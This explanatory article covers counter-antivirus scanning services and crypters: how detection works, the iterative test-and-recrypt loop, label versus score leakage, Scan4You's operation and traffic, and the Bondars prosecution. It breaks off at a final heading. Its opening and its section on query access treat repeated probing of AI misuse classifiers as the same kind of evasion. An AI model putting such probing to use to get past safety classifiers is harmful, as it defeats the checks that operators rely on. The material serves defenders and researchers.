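# Counter-antivirus scanning services and crypters: how attackers test malware before release, and what repeated probing means for AI misuse classifiers

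## How malware detection works and why attackers test against it

Counter-antivirus (CAV) services are websites that run a customer's file through many antivirus products at once, report which ones detect it, and promise not to share the file with the vendors. They serve people who write or spread malware, which is software that steals passwords, locks files for ransom or gives an outsider control of a computer. A crypter is software, or a service, that encrypts and disguises malware so that products which used to recognise it no longer do. With both, an attacker can revise malware in private until no product detects it, and only then send it to victims. Police and prosecutors have pursued this business for years, in cases that include the CAV services Scan4You and AVCheck.

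Operators of AI systems are exposed in a similar way. They screen requests and answers with misuse classifiers, which are models that detect forbidden uses. Anyone with an account can try one phrasing after another and note which ones get through. Malware authors have been testing antivirus products in much the same way for far longer.

### How an engine reaches a verdict

The antivirus engine is the part of a security product that decides whether a file, an address or a behaviour is malicious. Its oldest tool is the signature, a stored pattern that identifies malware the vendor already knows. The simplest signature is a fingerprint of the entire file, which stops matching if one byte changes. Better signatures match a stretch of code that survives small edits. *Digital camouflage* notes that signatures work only after someone has profiled the malicious code, and that attackers can easily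 make variants. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber-security agency, issued this advisory on crypters with Google Cloud and Britain's National Crime Agency on 8 September 2026.

Heuristic detection does not require an exact match. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender Antivirus uses rules that identify file characteristics similar to those of known malware, and small machine-learning models on the device that classify files within milliseconds. An emulation engine lets the file unpack itself in a simulated environment so that the product can inspect the unpacked contents.

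All of this happens before the program runs on the real machine. Behavioural detection starts once it runs. The engine monitors the program's actions and stops it if their sequence matches an attack. Memory scanning also happens at this stage. Malware that was encrypted on the disk has to decrypt itself to work, and the engine can then find it in the computer's memory.

Vendors also run checks in the cloud. When Defender can't identify a file, it sends a description of the file, or the file itself, to Microsoft, where larger models examine it and a sandbox (an isolated test computer) may run it. Other checks use the vendor's records to assess a file's reputation. SmartScreen, the Windows component that checks downloads, considers whether a trusted publisher signed the file and whether other people have downloaded this exact file without trouble. Each new version of an unsigned file has to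 build its reputation from scratch, and Microsoft warns developers that this can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installations. Until then, the user sees a warning. This is a problem for crypters, because changing a file so that it no longer matches a known malware signature also makes it a file nobody has downloaded before. The user can still choose "Run anyway" unless an employer's policy forbids it.

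A multi-engine scanner, meaning any service that runs one file through many engines, tests only some of these detection methods. It tests signatures, heuristics and any file models and emulation built into each engine. It does not run the program on a victim's computer and wait, so it does not test behaviour monitoring or live memory scanning. It also supplies no download history for a reputation check. Cloud models are used only if the scanner lets the engines contact their vendors.

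AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) indicates how much the missing layers matter. In March 2026 this independent laboratory tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples. The testers scanned every file with the computer offline and again online, then ran whatever the scans had missed. On average, the products detected 91.2% of the samples offline and 96.8% online, and had stopped 99.79% in total after the remaining files were run. The average product therefore missed about 320 files in the online scan but let only about 21 infect the machine. Some products depend on the later layers far more than others. Panda's detected 56.1% of the samples offline and 88.2% online, but stopped 99.17% in total.

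These figures probably overstate how well the products detect freshly crypted malware. The laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February, so vendors had about a month to learn to detect them before the test, and the test doesn't include malware authors revising files that were detected. The test also shows why vendors cannot simply make their rules stricter. The products wrongly flagged between 2 and 54 clean programs, and the laboratory marks them down for false alarms because these can cause as much trouble as an infection.

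### Why an uploaded sample loses its value

Competing antivirus companies share malware samples, and much of this sharing runs through VirusTotal, a website that inspects files with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists and, by its own count, analyses over two million files a day. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the results go to the person who submitted the file and to partner companies, which use them to improve their products. Paying customers may get the file itself. According to its *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, VirusTotal also sends antivirus laboratories the malware they failed to detect, which is the practice that hurts malware authors most. If an author uploads a new sample that five engines flag and sixty miss, the upload helps deliver the file to the laboratories behind the sixty.

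Antivirus vendors also copy one another's detections. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes an earlier study in which researchers rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. They found five groups of engines that changed their verdicts at similar times, and concluded that vendors widely copy one another's labels. The copying has limits, however. In a separate study of 734,000 programs, which the same paper describes, some groups of engines agreed closely, but there was no consensus across all the engines.

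Installed antivirus products also send data, known as telemetry, back to their vendors. Even testing malware on the attacker's own computer, with an ordinary product in its usual settings, can therefore expose the sample to the vendor. Some attackers have tested on VirusTotal anyway.

VirusTotal sells a confidential option called *Private Scanning*. Nobody outside the customer's organisation can see a submitted file, and the service deletes it, usually after 24 hours. But its scan report leaves out the antivirus engines' verdicts, which are the one thing a malware author wants. CAV services sell both the verdicts and the secrecy.

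Keeping files secret makes scanning less accurate, even for legitimate businesses. OPSWAT, whose multi-engine scanner serves enterprises, does not allow customers' data to leave the organisation. It therefore runs CrowdStrike's security engine without the cloud feature, and accepts that this copy will miss files that CrowdStrike's servers would catch. A CAV service that keeps its promise of secrecy presumably also has to cut its engines off from their vendors, so its customers learn nothing about the checks on the vendors' servers. The gap between 91.2% and 96.8% in the March test gives a rough idea of how much detection is lost. AV-Comparatives says that vendors who keep part of the protection in the cloud prevent malware authors from adapting quickly to new detection rules.

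### The test-and-change loop

A diagram by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how criminals test malware before release. The criminal disguises a malware file with a crypter, then uploads it to a counter-antivirus (CAV) service. In the diagram, the service scans the file with four antivirus engines, and one detects it. Because of that one detection, the criminal runs the file through the crypter again. Once none of the four engines detects the file, it is considered "fully undetectable", or FUD in sellers' shorthand, and the criminal releases it.

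The attacker does not need to know why an engine flagged a file. Repeated blind attempts are enough if each one is cheap. The agency reports that a single automated crypt starts at US$25, and that one crypter service can turn one malware file into hundreds of files with different signatures.

A crypter consists of a builder and a stub. The criminal or the service runs the builder, which encrypts and scrambles the original program and writes out a new file. The file also contains the stub, a small piece of unencrypted code. When a victim opens the file, the stub runs first, restores the original program and starts it. The malware can then work as it did before. The builder can make the next copy different by using a new encryption key.

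A computer cannot execute encrypted code, so the stub has to stay unencrypted, and a vendor can try to write a signature for it. Vendors cannot treat every wrapped file as malicious, though, because honest software companies also compress their programs and scramble the code to protect it from copying. Defenders have another chance to detect the original program once it has been decrypted in memory. The advisory therefore recommends shifting effort from scanning files on disk to scanning memory while programs run, and building detections around behaviour that crypters have in common. Some crypters try to evade these methods too, for instance by shutting the program down if it is running in an analyst's virtual machine.

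The loop also makes sharing samples less useful, because by the time a vendor has found a crypted file and shared a detection for it, the criminal may have crypted the malware again and stopped using that file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cruciferra Crypter Uses Process Ghosting to Evade Detection* reports that in July 2026 the security company Proofpoint saw new samples from one crypter reach VirusTotal every few minutes. The Australian agency expects analysts who track file signatures to fall behind.

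### What "fully undetected" means

FUD can stand for "fully undetectable" or "fully undetected". A scan can support only the second claim, which means that none of the engines in that scan flagged the file at the time.

A clean scan result goes out of date quickly. Vendors issue new signatures constantly, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to update theirs at least daily, so a clean result from Monday may be based on signatures that careful users have replaced by Tuesday.

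Scan results also depend on which engines the service runs. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that VirusTotal regularly added scanners to its reports and removed others, including some that had labelled apps correctly. The engine in a scanner can also differ from the one on a victim's computer. VirusTotal runs command-line versions, which may lack the desktop product's behavioural analysis, and it says that vendors very often tune these versions for it, with stronger heuristics or signatures still in testing. A file can therefore be detected on VirusTotal but missed by the product on sale, or the reverse. Operators of CAV services also have to choose versions and settings, and their customers have little means of checking them.

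A customer who buys scans by a long list of products can also get fewer independent results than the list suggests, because some products share an engine. According to AV-Comparatives, three other products in its test use Bitdefender's engine, three use Avira's, and AVG and Norton use Avast's. The 20 products therefore use about 13 engines. Avast, AVG and Norton had identical figures in every column of the results, including nine false alarms each.

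The most serious limit is that the scan usually examines a file without running it. In the same test, running the files exposed more than nine in ten of those that an average product had missed in its online scan. The Australian agency carefully calls the results of a CAV scan "indicative" of what legitimate software would detect. Its advisory includes a fictional story about a criminal named Jane, who gets a clean scan and then robs a company unnoticed, but it gives no figure for how often files with a clean scan also evade a real, running product.

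### Query access, fixed detectors and scores

A CAV service sells what research on attacks against machine-learning systems calls query access, the ability to submit inputs to a detector and see its verdicts. In a set of slides, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists query access among the capabilities an attacker may have, along with control over the training data, the model or the source code. It requires less than the others because the attacker doesn't need to see inside the detector.

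A fixed detector is one that does not change between an attacker's successive queries. How close a real detector comes to this depends largely on who sees the queries. If a scanner shares samples, a query can change the detector, because the vendor receives the missed file and writes a signature for it. If a CAV service keeps its promise not to share samples, its customers' queries don't change the detector. The engines still receive updates based on what vendors have learned elsewhere, but the detector changes little over an afternoon of revisions. The attacker can then build on earlier answers, because a change that removed a flag will very likely still remove it an hour later.

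Detectors also differ in how much each answer reveals. Many compute a score s(x) for an input x, say between 0 and 1, and flag the input when the score reaches some threshold t. A detector may return the score itself or only a verdict, which is whether s(x) ≥ t. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) notes that any model open to queries must provide at least a label, which here is the verdict.

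Suppose the threshold t is 0.5 and the first version of a file scores 0.93. The attacker changes something, and the score falls to 0.71. An attacker who sees the scores knows the change helped and keeps it, but one who sees only verdicts gets two flags and can't tell that anything improved. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a score to two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to about 6.7 bits. *SoK* (2023), a survey of query-based attacks, makes the same distinction for classifiers with many classes, where even a confidence score for the top class alone gives the attacker more information than the name of that class.

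An attacker's options depend on whether the model returns scores or only labels. *PredCoin* (2021) describes an earlier technique for estimating a model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input change the score fastest. The technique works when the model returns scores, but it is ineffective and wastes queries when the model returns only labels. Hiding the score makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, since the same paper examines four attacks that need only labels.

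An antivirus engine typically returns a verdict on a scanned file, perhaps with a name for the malware it has matched. A multi-engine scan gives the CAV customer dozens of these verdicts, which together amount to a score. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) defines this score as the number of detections divided by the number of engines, which was about 55 on VirusTotal at the time. The researchers used it to sort their training data, treating files that scored 0 as benign and those that scored 0.3 or more as malware. A malware author can use the same score to track whether changes to a file are making it harder to detect.

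It is less clear how much a crypter's customer gains from knowing the fraction of engines that flag a file. Crypting the file again replaces the whole wrapping at once, so a drop from 20 flags to 8 may be due more to luck than to anything the customer could repeat. The fraction is most useful to an attacker who makes small changes and can tell which flags each one removed.

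## Scan4You: how the service worked and what its traffic revealed

Scan4You sold verdicts of this kind from 2009 until May 2017 and was the largest known CAV service of its time. Two men ran it. Ruslans Bondars, a software developer in Riga, built and maintained the site. His childhood friend Jurijs Martisevs, a Russian citizen, advertised it on hacking forums and dealt with customers. In 2018 Martisevs pleaded guilty in a Virginia court, and a jury there convicted Bondars.

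Much of the public record comes from those who helped close Scan4You, chiefly American prosecutors and Trend Micro, a Japanese antivirus company that watched the service's traffic for five years and passed findings to the FBI. The fullest account is Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, released after the verdict.

### The operators and their other businesses

The domain scan4you.biz was registered on 22 September 2009 under the name Vasilij Kovalchuk, which Trend Micro thinks was a pseudonym of Bondars. Both men were already involved in cybercrime by then. Trend Micro traces Martisevs's activities back to 2006 and connects both men to Eva Pharmacy, a group that sold prescription drugs through spam. An email address that Bondars very likely controlled was also used to register domains for SpyEye and ZeuS, two programs that steal banking logins. When Bondars appealed his conviction,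 Judge Diaz (2020), in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, cited testimony and online messages showing that the pair used Scan4You to develop their own malware.

Trend Micro thinks that some CAV services begin as scanners that gangs build for their own campaigns, then share with associates, and eventually open to anyone who will pay. The company doesn't claim that Scan4You grew this way, though the operators' own use of it would be consistent with that. Other groups kept their scanners to themselves. Rove Digital, an Estonian gang that made money from fraudulent ad clicks, had an internal one by 2009. The criminals behind the Mevade malware, who worked from Ukraine and Israel, planned one too, but Trend Micro doesn't know whether they finished it.

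A criminal record of this sort probably helped the business. Customers were sending unreleased malware to strangers who could have sold it or passed it to an antivirus company, and they had little way of checking whether that happened. According to Trend Micro, other cybercriminals respected the two men and trusted them with their files. According to the statement of facts that Martisevs signed, the service had thousands of users and scanned millions of malicious files. The US broadcaster Voice of America puts the number of customers at more than 30,000.

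### Running forty antivirus products at once

A customer submitted a file or a web address, and Scan4You checked it with more than 35 antivirus engines and returned their verdicts. (Trend Micro also gives the number of products as around 40.) The products ran on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share one physical machine. Trend Micro mentions around 100 virtual machines when describing the work involved in a counter-antivirus (CAV) service.

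Most of that work is upkeep. Every product needs regular updates to keep its verdicts current. Each also has a feedback loop that sends telemetry to its vendor. The operators had to switch this off or block it with a firewall, which required understanding each product well enough to avoid stopping the updates as well.

Running the products this way could also break vendors' licence terms. According to Symantec's *Scan4You Masterminds Found Guilty by U.S. Court*, the company's Vikram Thakur testified for the prosecution that such a service would violate Symantec's licence agreement.

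Scan4You charged $0.15 for a single scan or $30 a month for up to 100,000 scans, so the subscription was cheaper for anyone scanning more than 200 files a month. An allowance that large makes more sense for customers who automated their testing than for people uploading files by hand. Scan4You offered an application programming interface (API), which let customers' own programs submit files without anyone visiting the website. Customers could pay by PayPal, WebMoney or Bitcoin.

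The API also let other people sell Scan4You's results as their own. Trend Micro lists seven resellers, including Indetectables for Spanish speakers, RazorScanner for Germans and the British-run Refud.me. The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S* describes a franchise scheme, managed by Martisevs, in which entrepreneurs outside Russia paid to open local scanning sites on Scan4You's infrastructure. The market therefore looked more crowded than it was, and a malware author who checked a file with two of these brands may have had Scan4You scan it both times.

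Trend Micro estimated from the number of scans and the price list that Scan4You earned around $15,000 a month in 2013. That equals the revenue from 500 monthly subscriptions. But the web summary of Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* gives the figure as "up to" $15,000.

The plea deal allows a rough check on the 2013 revenue estimate. According to The Register's *Russian anti-antivirus security tester pleads guilty to certifying attack code* (2018), Martisevs agreed to hand over more than $125,000 in profits from eight years. Diaz notes that Bondars received half of the proceeds. If Martisevs took the other half, and if $125,000 is close to all he made, the two men cleared about $250,000, or $2,600 a month. That is about a sixth of the 2013 estimate. Both figures indicate a small business, and they don't contradict each other, because the estimate is for one year's revenue while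 the plea figure is for eight years' profit and was negotiated by lawyers.

### Why so small a business mattered

Trend Micro thought the operators could have earned far more from click fraud or stealing from bank accounts, but their income is a poor measure of the service's value to its customers. Without a CAV service, getting the same results would have meant installing some 40 products, keeping them updated and stopping each one from reporting to its vendor. An established gang like Rove Digital could build its own scanner, but a beginner probably couldn't, and could get the results from Scan4You for 15 cents. Trend Micro thinks CAV services matter mainly because they make it easier for newcomers to get started and to advance.

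Two people did all that upkeep, and thousands of customers benefited. Some of those customers sold malware to others, who could benefit from the testing without having heard of Scan4You. The Register describes one such seller, with the initials ZS, who used Scan4You to check a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types. ZS sold it to more than 3,000 buyers, who are thought to have infected over 16,000 computers.

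The plea papers state that the service enabled the creation of malware used in hundreds of thousands of attacks, according to the security news site Naked Security.

### Two customers in the prosecutors' account

Prosecutors emphasized two customers most. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* says one of them tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million credit and debit card numbers from stores across the United States, along with about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. The department doesn't name the retailer, but press reports identify it as Target, which had a breach in November 2013. The Daily Beast, citing the plea papers, reports that the hackers submitted variations of their card-stealing code four times in two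 weeks, then deployed it on the weekend of Black Friday, one of the busiest U.S. shopping days.

The other customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that criminals used to steal money from victims' bank accounts. According to the Justice Department, Citadel infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. Its developer built Scan4You's API into the toolkit so that users could scan their malware, change it and scan it again without going to Scan4You's website.

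These accounts show that the customers used Scan4You, but not that it caused the losses. To show causation, somebody would need evidence that antivirus products would have caught the malware if its authors had not tested it, and that catching it would have prevented the theft.

Evidence from the Target case counts against both steps. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018) reports testimony that the hackers did not use Scan4You to help them get into Target's systems or steal the information. A Verizon expert who had helped investigate the breach said the tested files were probably used to find where Target stored its payment data. This seems to conflict with the prosecutors' statement that the thieves used the tested malware to steal the card numbers. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a program that locates the payment data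 contributes to the theft even if another program copies the card numbers.

Bondars also said in his court filings that the hackers had run their malware through a mainstream virus-detection service, so Scan4You was not their only source of verdicts. He added that Target's own security system had detected the breach, but the company ignored it. I think this second point is harder to reconcile with a claim that Scan4You caused the theft, since the theft went ahead even though the breach had been detected.

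The testing may still have helped the attackers, because a cruder version of the malware might have set off an earlier alarm, or one that blocked the program automatically. It would help to know how many engines flagged each of the four versions, but the prosecutors' statement doesn't give those counts.

The connection to Citadel is closer, because the developer built scanning into the toolkit, but the $500 million covers losses from everything Citadel's users did with it. The Justice Department doesn't estimate how many of them used the scanning feature, or how many infections would have failed without it. Both sums are losses from crimes in which somebody used Scan4You, and the share that Scan4You added is unknown.

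### How the address checks reached Trend Micro

In the summer of 2012, Trend Micro's researchers were following a group that rented out g01pack, an exploit kit that attacked visitors to a web page through flaws in their software. The group usually planted the kit by breaking into advertising servers. Trend Micro's products use a web reputation system to check whether a web address is dangerous. The researchers noticed in the system's logs that, minutes before new g01pack pages went into use, a couple of computers in Latvia checked whether the system already blocked those pages.

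The same computers returned every day and looked up many other malicious addresses, including some that Trend Micro had never seen. They also regularly looked up a test address under scan4you.net that hosted nothing and served only to confirm that Scan4You's scanning scripts still worked. The researchers could tell from these lookups that the computers were Scan4You's. Trend Micro recorded this test, which it calls a heartbeat, until May 2017.

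Scan4You's website promised customers that "no reports will be send to developers of this anti-virus system". The operators mostly kept that promise for files. The feedback loop was usually off, so Trend Micro received information about scanned files only during limited periods. An engine can compare a file with signatures stored on the same machine, but Scan4You's setup sent every address check to Trend Micro's servers. The operators couldn't block those requests without losing the verdicts they were selling.

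Scan4You's operators announced on 11 April 2012 that the service now checked domains, IP addresses and web addresses against Trend Micro's product. Trend Micro thinks they should have known that these checks were visible to the company, and knows of no warning they gave customers. Two competitors that opened in 2013, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, exposed their customers' address checks to Trend Micro in the same way, though VirusCheckMate told its customers about this.

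### What the queries gave away

Trend Micro's most useful finding was which addresses criminals were about to use. According to its *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, malware authors usually checked their landing pages, or the servers from which they controlled infected computers, just before starting a campaign. The company could often block a new domain before the attack began. A customer could therefore pay for a check and get a clean result, but the check itself could lead Trend Micro to block the address. Trend Micro's part of the scan thus changed in response to the web addresses customers checked, although they had been promised something close to a fixed detector.

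Trend Micro doesn't say how many domains it blocked this way, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. It also doesn't discuss the risk that a customer who checked the same address again an hour later might find it newly blocked and guess why. If many customers had done so, they might have stopped checking addresses, and the company would have lost its warnings. The checks continued for five years, so either few customers noticed or those who did found the service worth using anyway.

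A single request would have revealed little. A reputation system checks addresses, mostly for ordinary customers' computers. The Latvian requests stood out because a few machines sent requests day after day about many unrelated addresses that soon turned out to be malicious. To see this pattern, Trend Micro had to record which machine sent each request and which address it was about, then compare those records with the attacks that followed.

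The requests came from Scan4You's machines rather than its customers', so Trend Micro could see that somebody was testing an address but couldn't identify the customer from the request itself. The operators revealed their identities in other ways. Bondars registered domains for banking malware with a Gmail account that carried his real name and photograph, and he let relatives keep personal websites on the same infrastructure as Scan4You.

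At the trial, the two sides disputed how much Trend Micro's information had contributed to the criminal case. An FBI agent testified that he had identified Bondars through court orders and the contents of email accounts. Bondars's lawyers claimed that Trend Micro had improperly entered Scan4You's administrative page and given the FBI what it found there. The agent conceded that he "may have" relied on information from the company, and the trial court found no basis for alleging that it was illegal for him to do so.

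### Traffic from 2013 to 2017

Trend Micro's web summary includes the counts behind its charts. These counts come from a sample of the address checks, so they show rises and falls but not totals. The monthly figures appear to be daily averages, each listed one month late. For example, the daily counts for April 2017 average 3,674, the figure listed for May. The averages for January, February and March also match the figures listed for the following months.

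On this reading, the sampled checks fell from about 3,050 a day in the spring of 2014 to 300 a day in the spring of 2016, then recovered to 3,674 a day in April 2017. Scan4You was checking more addresses in its last week than at any other time in these records. The sampled checks averaged about 7,600 a day over the first eight days of May, with a high of 9,657 on 5 May, and stopped on 9 May.

Other accounts of the service's growth don't fit this curve. Voice of America puts its peak in 2016, the year address checks were lowest. Trend Micro itself writes that Scan4You became more popular after 2013 and that its revenue may have doubled or tripled. These claims could be right if customers were scanning more files while checking fewer addresses, which is possible because address checks were added late to a service built for files. But in that case, the number of address checks is a poor measure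 of how many customers Scan4You had.

Trend Micro doesn't explain the surge in the last weeks. Scan4You had an API and offered 100,000 scans for $30, so a few customers running scripts could have produced much of it. The Daily Beast reports that police took Martisevs off a train at the Latvian border in April 2017, whereas Trend Micro dates the arrests to May. If the April date is right, traffic kept climbing for a time after one of the two operators was in custody.

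### Where the customers went

When Scan4You closed, VirusCheckMate was the only major competitor still running, since AVDetect had gone offline in 2016. Trend Micro expected many Scan4You users to move to VirusCheckMate, but the address checks from that service stayed roughly flat in May and June 2017. Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's users had apparently stopped using counter-antivirus services altogether.

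Trend Micro could compare the three services because all of them sent it their address checks, and Scan4You sent the most throughout 2015. VirusCheckMate's smaller count didn't jump, as it should have if most of the customers who checked addresses had moved there together.

The conclusion about all users is much weaker. Trend Micro was counting address checks, and VirusCheckMate warned its customers that those went to antivirus vendors. Someone who moved there after the arrests had good reason to scan only files, which Trend Micro would not have seen. The period from 9 May to the end of June is also only a little over seven weeks, and cautious criminals may well have waited that long to see whether the police would act against VirusCheckMate next. In May 2018 Ed Cabrera, Trend Micro's chief security officer, told Voice of America that the usual move to copycat sites had not yet happened,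 but the article gives no new measurements.

Trend Micro's logs would not have shown a CAV service that didn't offer address checks or didn't include Trend Micro's product in them, nor a gang's private scanner that ran without such checks. Trend Micro worded its account of the convictions more narrowly than its research paper, writing that most users seem to have stopped using a "public" CAV service. That leaves open the possibility that some used private ones.

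In September 2018 the Los Angeles Times wrote that services like Scan4You were still easy to find online, and prosecutors said Scan4You had inspired copycats. Police seized another such service, AVCheck, in 2025. This doesn't show that Scan4You's former customers were using these services, but it makes a lasting move away from CAV services less likely than the flat line at VirusCheckMate suggests.

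The shutdown deprived Trend Micro of a source of early warnings, a loss its reports don't mention. While Scan4You was running, the company often learned of a malicious address from the service's requests before the first victim could reach it. Those requests stopped arriving after 9 May 2017, and Trend Micro couldn't see the tests of any customer who continued elsewhere.

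## United States v. Bondars: when selling malware scans is a crime

To convict the men who ran Scan4You, American prosecutors had to do more than show that criminals had used it. It is legal to scan a file with dozens of antivirus engines, as VirusTotal does, and to withhold the file from the engines' vendors, as OPSWAT does. Someone who sells scans may also have no contact with the customer who later breaks into a computer, and Ruslans Bondars, who built Scan4You, said he never communicated with its users directly.

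Prosecutors charged Bondars with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting. Under American law, a person aids and abets a crime by doing something to further it, intending to make it easier to commit. A conspirator agrees with others to commit a crime. Jurors can infer the agreement from circumstances, and a conspirator need not know who all the others are. Both charges therefore depended on what Bondars knew and intended.

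### Plea, verdict and sentence

His partner, Jurijs Martisevs, pleaded guilty in March 2018 to conspiracy and to aiding and abetting computer intrusion. The Daily Beast reported that the agreement would probably limit his sentence to 30 months, and that the court planned to sentence him on 6 July. Martisevs then told the jury at Bondars's trial that the two men had used Scan4You for their own malware and had known they were committing crimes.

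On 16 May 2018, after a five-day trial in Alexandria, Virginia, the jury convicted Bondars on three counts: conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking; conspiracy to commit wire fraud, or fraud by electronic communication; and aiding and abetting computer intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service* lists the convictions and a maximum penalty of 35 years but omits the acquittal, which Judge Diaz records in his opinion on the appeal.

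The jury found that Bondars had conspired to commit wire fraud, but not that he had helped anyone commit it. These findings are consistent, because conspiracy requires an agreement, while aiding and abetting requires that somebody committed the fraud and that the defendant meant to help. The verdict doesn't show which of those last two elements the jurors thought was missing.

On 21 September 2018 Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison and three years of supervised release. He postponed his decision on how much Bondars should forfeit or pay to victims.

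### The $20.5 billion loss

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court also found that the offences caused a loss of $20.5 billion. The department doesn't explain how the court arrived at this figure, and Diaz doesn't discuss it.

Loss matters because federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2021 Primer Loss* (2021) defines loss as the greater of the actual loss and the loss the offender intended. A judge needs only a reasonable estimate and can choose among competing methods of calculating it. Restitution is a separate question, so the $20.5 billion loss finding didn't mean Bondars owed anyone that amount.

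The court probably reached the $20.5 billion figure by counting $500 for each stolen payment card, as the guidelines allow, and adding losses from the Citadel malware. One Scan4You customer had tested malware linked to the theft of about 40 million cards, which at $500 each comes to $20 billion. The $500 million in fraud losses that prosecutors attributed to Citadel brings the total to $20.5 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memo USA v. Iulian Dolan* (2013) uses the same $500 rate in an unrelated case, multiplying it by 6,000 stolen cards to get a loss of $3 million. Neither the department's announcement nor the appeal opinion confirms that the court calculated the loss this way.

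If it did, nearly all of the loss was a fixed charge per card. The retailer's own expenses from the breach were about $292 million, or $7.30 per card. The charge may not have changed the recommended sentence, though, because the retailer's expenses and the Citadel losses alone total $792 million, and the guidelines' scale stops rising at $550 million. The court's decision to count all the losses from both crimes against Bondars would have mattered more, even though witnesses had testified that Scan4You played little part in the card theft.

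### Selling to criminals and conspiring with them

Bondars appealed to the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers Virginia. A three-judge panel upheld all the convictions on 10 January 2020. Much of the appeal was about what O'Grady should have told the jury.

Selling something to a criminal doesn't by itself make the seller part of the buyer's conspiracy, because the seller may not have agreed to the crime. Bondars's lawyers wanted O'Grady to tell the jury this in a buyer-seller instruction. He refused, partly because he thought the instruction came from Wharton's Rule, which didn't apply to the case. Under that rule, when a crime takes two people to commit, their agreement to commit it is presumed not to be a separate conspiracy. He also pointed out that Bondars was accused of conspiring with Martisevs, who was a partner rather than a customer.

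The appeal judges upheld the refusal without deciding whether O'Grady was right about Wharton's Rule. They thought it very unlikely that the jury had convicted Bondars for sales alone, given the extensive evidence of his agreement with Martisevs. O'Grady had also told jurors that they could convict Bondars only if he knew the purpose of the conspiracy and deliberately joined it.

Diaz contrasted this with *United States v. Lewis*, an earlier case in the same court. Most of the evidence in *Lewis* concerned the defendant's dealings with a government agent. A person cannot legally conspire with a government agent, and the court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury so. By the same reasoning, a person who runs a scanning service alone and deals only with customers would have a better claim to the buyer-seller instruction than Bondars had.

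### "A" crime or "the" crime

His lawyers also objected that the verdict form asked whether Bondars knew "a" computer intrusion was occurring or about to occur, rather than "the" intrusion. Scan4You had thousands of users, so at almost any time one of them was probably about to break into a computer. The lawyers argued that "a" let the jury convict Bondars over any possible offence by any unknown user.

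Diaz replied that jurors had to read the rest of the form. The form also required Bondars to have intended to further "that computer intrusion", which tied his intention to a crime he knew about. Diaz added that the word "the" might have led jurors to think Bondars had to know every conspirator's identity, which the law doesn't require.

This reply addresses the wording better than the underlying worry. Diaz doesn't identify any intrusion by a customer that Bondars knew about in advance, and he never mentions Target or Citadel. The clearest evidence that Bondars knew of particular crimes concerns the malware he and Martisevs tested for themselves. The court inferred his connection to customers' crimes from how he ran and advertised the business.

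The defence cited *United States v. Superior Growers Supply* (1992), in which prosecutors accused the owner of a garden supply store of conspiring to help customers grow marijuana. Another appeal court found that indictment defective because it alleged lawful sales but didn't allege that anyone had grown marijuana, or that the store's lawful acts had furthered such a crime. Diaz thought O'Grady had given jurors the guidance on knowledge and intent that was missing from the earlier case.

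Bondars's lawyers also relied on *Superior Growers* to argue that proving a conspiracy to aid and abet a crime requires proving that somebody committed the crime. Diaz did not decide this question. The two conspiracy counts listed eight criminal aims in total, and the jury had found Bondars guilty of every one, so the convictions would stand even if the instructions on aiding and abetting were wrong.

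### The defence of honest uses

Bondars said he had built Scan4You for legitimate purposes and didn't know what any individual user was planning. His lawyers tried to show why an honest person might want a scanner that antivirus companies couldn't see into, partly by questioning the FBI agent about Trend Micro's help. O'Grady limited those questions, but the appeal judges found that the defence still had enough opportunity to make its case.

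At the sentencing hearing, defence lawyer Jessica Carmichael argued that all online businesses have both legitimate and illegitimate users. According to the Los Angeles Times, O'Grady called this "an interesting theory" but said it didn't apply in criminal cases. He told Bondars there was "zero chance" he hadn't known about the harm. Prosecutor Kellen Dwyer had argued in writing that malware often has theoretical lawful uses too, and that Bondars was not the first person charged with selling a product that could be used for good or bad purposes.

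Prosecutors argued that Scan4You's promise of secrecy set it apart from legitimate scanning services. But secrecy is too simple a test of legality, because honest businesses also want private scans. For example, a software company might privately scan an unreleased program to find out whether antivirus products will wrongly block it.

Besides secrecy, Diaz relied on evidence that Bondars and Martisevs advertised Scan4You on hacking forums, ran malware ads on its website and made agreements with prolific hackers. They used aliases because, in words Diaz quoted from the trial record, they believed they were "doing something illegal". He also cited the site's description of itself as a malware scan, but this is weak evidence because legitimate scanners also look for malware.

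The partners' private messages were probably the most damaging evidence. In 2013 Martisevs told Bondars that American authorities were investigating Scan4You, and Bondars replied that they needed to be discreet. Later Martisevs sent him an article about criminal services that described Scan4You as perhaps the best known of its kind, and wrote, "This is all about us." They also discussed the arrest of a Scan4You partner in Britain. Both times they considered scaling back but kept the service running as usual.

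Some of the messages dated from before Scan4You opened in 2009 and concerned other hacking schemes. O'Grady admitted them as evidence of motive, intent and knowledge, and instructed jurors on their limited use. According to the Los Angeles Times, court documents showed that Bondars had used malware to rob people and to trick them into buying antivirus services they didn't need. If a developer without that past made the same argument about honest uses, it would be much harder to disprove.

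### Blank plastic cards

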